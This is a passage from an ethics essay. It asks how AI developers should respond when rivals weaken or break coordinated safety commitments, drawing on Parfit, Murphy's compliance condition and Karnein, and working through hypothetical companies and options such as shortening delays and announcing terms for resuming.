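| 1 | 110 | 109 | 437 |
| 2 | 120 | 119 | 477 |
| 5 | 150 | 149 | 597 |
| 10 | 200 | 199 | 797 |

No company's change raises the sum by more than 2.3 per cent, and Alder, Birch and Cedar are always more careful than Dune. Yet after ten rounds, nearly twice as many dangerous requests succeed. The same change also looks smaller as the sum grows. When Alder lets through another 10 requests, the sum rises by 2.2 per cent in the second round but by only 1.3 per cent in the tenth.

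This ratchet continues only if Dune keeps moving. If Dune had stayed at 110, the others would have stopped at 109. But a company that advertises having few restrictions has a reason to move, and so does a newcomer that wants to take Dune's place.

The companies could stop the ratchet by measuring every change from the starting point. Suppose they agreed that their changes together could raise the original 410 by at most 2.5 per cent, or about 10. Alder's first step would use 9, leaving almost nothing for Birch and Cedar. The companies would then have to decide who could use the allowance, and Alder could not claim it just by acting first.

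Parfit gives a moral reason for counting the steps together. In *Reasons and Persons*, he imagines a thousand torturers who together cause a thousand victims agony, though no victim could notice what any one torturer adds to the pain. Parfit thinks that each torturer still acts wrongly.

Safety policies could decline in the same way. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023. They worry that some of these companies will use Anthropic's 2026 changes as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the new reports and public goals that Anthropic introduced in exchange.

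### Should compliers do more than their share?

The philosopher Liam Murphy, in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), asks how much people must do for others when many who should help do nothing. He defends a *compliance condition*, which says that a moral principle should not demand more of those who comply with it than it would if everyone complied. If the rich could end a famine by each giving 1 per cent of their income, Murphy does not think the few who do give must each give half.

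Suppose a six-week delay costs Alder 2 when every developer delays, but 10 when Birch keeps selling and takes Alder's customers. The compliance condition limits Alder's required sacrifice to 2. If the cost rises in proportion to time, each week of delay without Birch costs Alder about 1.67. Alder therefore reaches the limit after a little over eight days and may then stop delaying.

The result depends heavily on how the cost builds up. If customers leave slowly at first, so that the cost rises with the square of the time, Alder has to wait about 2.7 weeks. If it loses most of those customers on the day Birch launches, it may reach the limit at once.

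Murphy's condition limits how much Alder must sacrifice, but Murphy still expects people to do as much good as they can within that limit. Alder should therefore ask whether a short delay would do the most good for a sacrifice of 2. Lifland expects a six-week delay to pretraining to gain only days, whereas Anthropic's 14-day rule, if kept up while companies automate AI research, would postpone the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. If both restraints required the same sacrifice, Alder should choose the 14-day wait, but Lifland does not estimate how much a company would sacrifice under either.

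The main difficulty in applying the condition to AI is that Murphy proposed it for duties to help people (duties of beneficence), not for duties not to harm them. A restaurant that keeps its meat cold may lose customers to a cheaper one that doesn't, so that refrigeration costs it 10 instead of the 2 it would cost if both complied. That doesn't permit it to run its refrigerators for only a fifth of the day to bring the cost back to 2.

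Much of what developers call restraint is a precaution against harming others, like refrigerating meat, rather than a contribution like giving to charity. Alder tests its model for eight weeks to keep it from helping someone kill people. Anthropic delayed its next model to protect the weights from thieves and make the model behave as intended, so its duty to finish that work does not shrink when rivals carry on. Murphy's condition applies more naturally to contributions beyond making one's own models safe, such as paying for outbreak detection or delaying a safe model to give other people time to prepare.

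Some philosophers reject the condition even for duties to help. Anja Karnein argues in *Putting Fairness in Its Place* (2014) that people can have a duty to take up the slack when others fail to do their part. Suppose two children are drowning and two adults on the bank could each easily save both. One adult walks away. Under Murphy's condition, the other may stop after saving one child, since that is all she would have had to do if both adults had helped. That is hard to accept, because her complaint is against the adult who left, not the second child.

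Karnein's view is more convincing when the extra sacrifice is small and somebody's life depends on it, and Murphy's when the demands are heavy and open-ended, as they would be if Alder had to make up for every careless company in the world. Even on Murphy's view, Alder is free to do more than its share.

### What Alder can do instead of giving up

Alder has many options between keeping every restraint and abandoning them all. In the original example, Birch starts selling in the fourth week of an eight-week test. Suppose Cedar is also taking the test and keeps waiting, and that the three companies have been sharing unpublished safety research.

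| Alder's response | What supports it | Where the support ends |
|---|---|---|
| It stops sending research to Birch | Fair play, because Birch no longer does its share, and the legal idea of withholding only what one owes the wrongdoer | Alder should still warn Birch about dangers to the public |
| It keeps waiting with Cedar | Its promise to Cedar, and fair play while Cedar's restraint still benefits Alder on balance | The balance may change if Birch takes enough customers |
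| It shortens a delay but keeps its safeguards | The lone-pause argument, if *b* would exceed *a* in the remaining weeks; Murphy's condition, if the delay is a form of help | Neither excuses selling a model that Alder has not shown to be safe |
| It loosens one safeguard | The marginal-risk argument, if Birch's model has already created the same danger | Repeated changes can add up to a large one |
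| It announces when it will resume | Hobbes's requirement to stay willing, and the need for assurance | Terms that nobody can check give little assurance |

Alder can immediately stop sending research, because this puts pressure on Birch without making Alder's own model more dangerous. Cedar has done nothing wrong, so Alder should consult it before changing anything that affects them both. If Alder and Cedar have to reduce the burden of testing, they could ask the laboratory to run the most important tests first. They might then finish in six weeks instead of eight without skipping any test that could reveal a serious danger.

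A developer should usually shorten a delay before it weakens a safeguard. The delay puts it behind its rivals, while the safeguard protects people for as long as the model is on sale. Safeguards can still be burdensome. Karnofsky says Anthropic's filters for chemical and biological weapons needed work from many departments and sometimes blocked legitimate customers. He is unsure whether they were worth the effort, but he believes Anthropic would not have made them so hard to get around without pressure from its policy. Anthropic kept these protections when it dropped its commitment to pause.

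Alder should announce any change before acting on it. The critical post on Anthropic's policy argues that the company was right to be open about withdrawing its commitments, but is still responsible for breaking promises that people had relied on. The harm is practical as well as moral, since rivals and governments will be slower to trust the next promise. This also matters for the lone-pause argument, because a company that abandons a commitment in order to preserve its influence may lose some influence by doing so.

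The announcement should include terms for resuming. Alder could promise to take its model off sale within two days, and complete the test, if Birch withdraws its own model and the laboratory confirms this. The announcement should also set a date for reviewing the decision if Birch does nothing.

Birch would have to believe these terms. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz quotes a letter in which employees of the leading developers say that the world lacks the tools to deliberately control the pace of frontier AI development, and describe "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Evaluators could provide some of those tools by confirming that a company had stopped.

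A reader of the critical post suggests that Anthropic could sell OpenAI an option to exchange OpenAI shares and some cash for Anthropic shares at a fixed rate. If OpenAI slowed down and Anthropic broke its word and raced ahead, Anthropic's shares would presumably gain value relative to OpenAI's. The option would then compensate OpenAI for part of its loss and make cheating less profitable for Anthropic. This would work only if investors rewarded the company that pulled ahead, and it would not help the people the race endangered. But it could make OpenAI less afraid of being the only one to stop.
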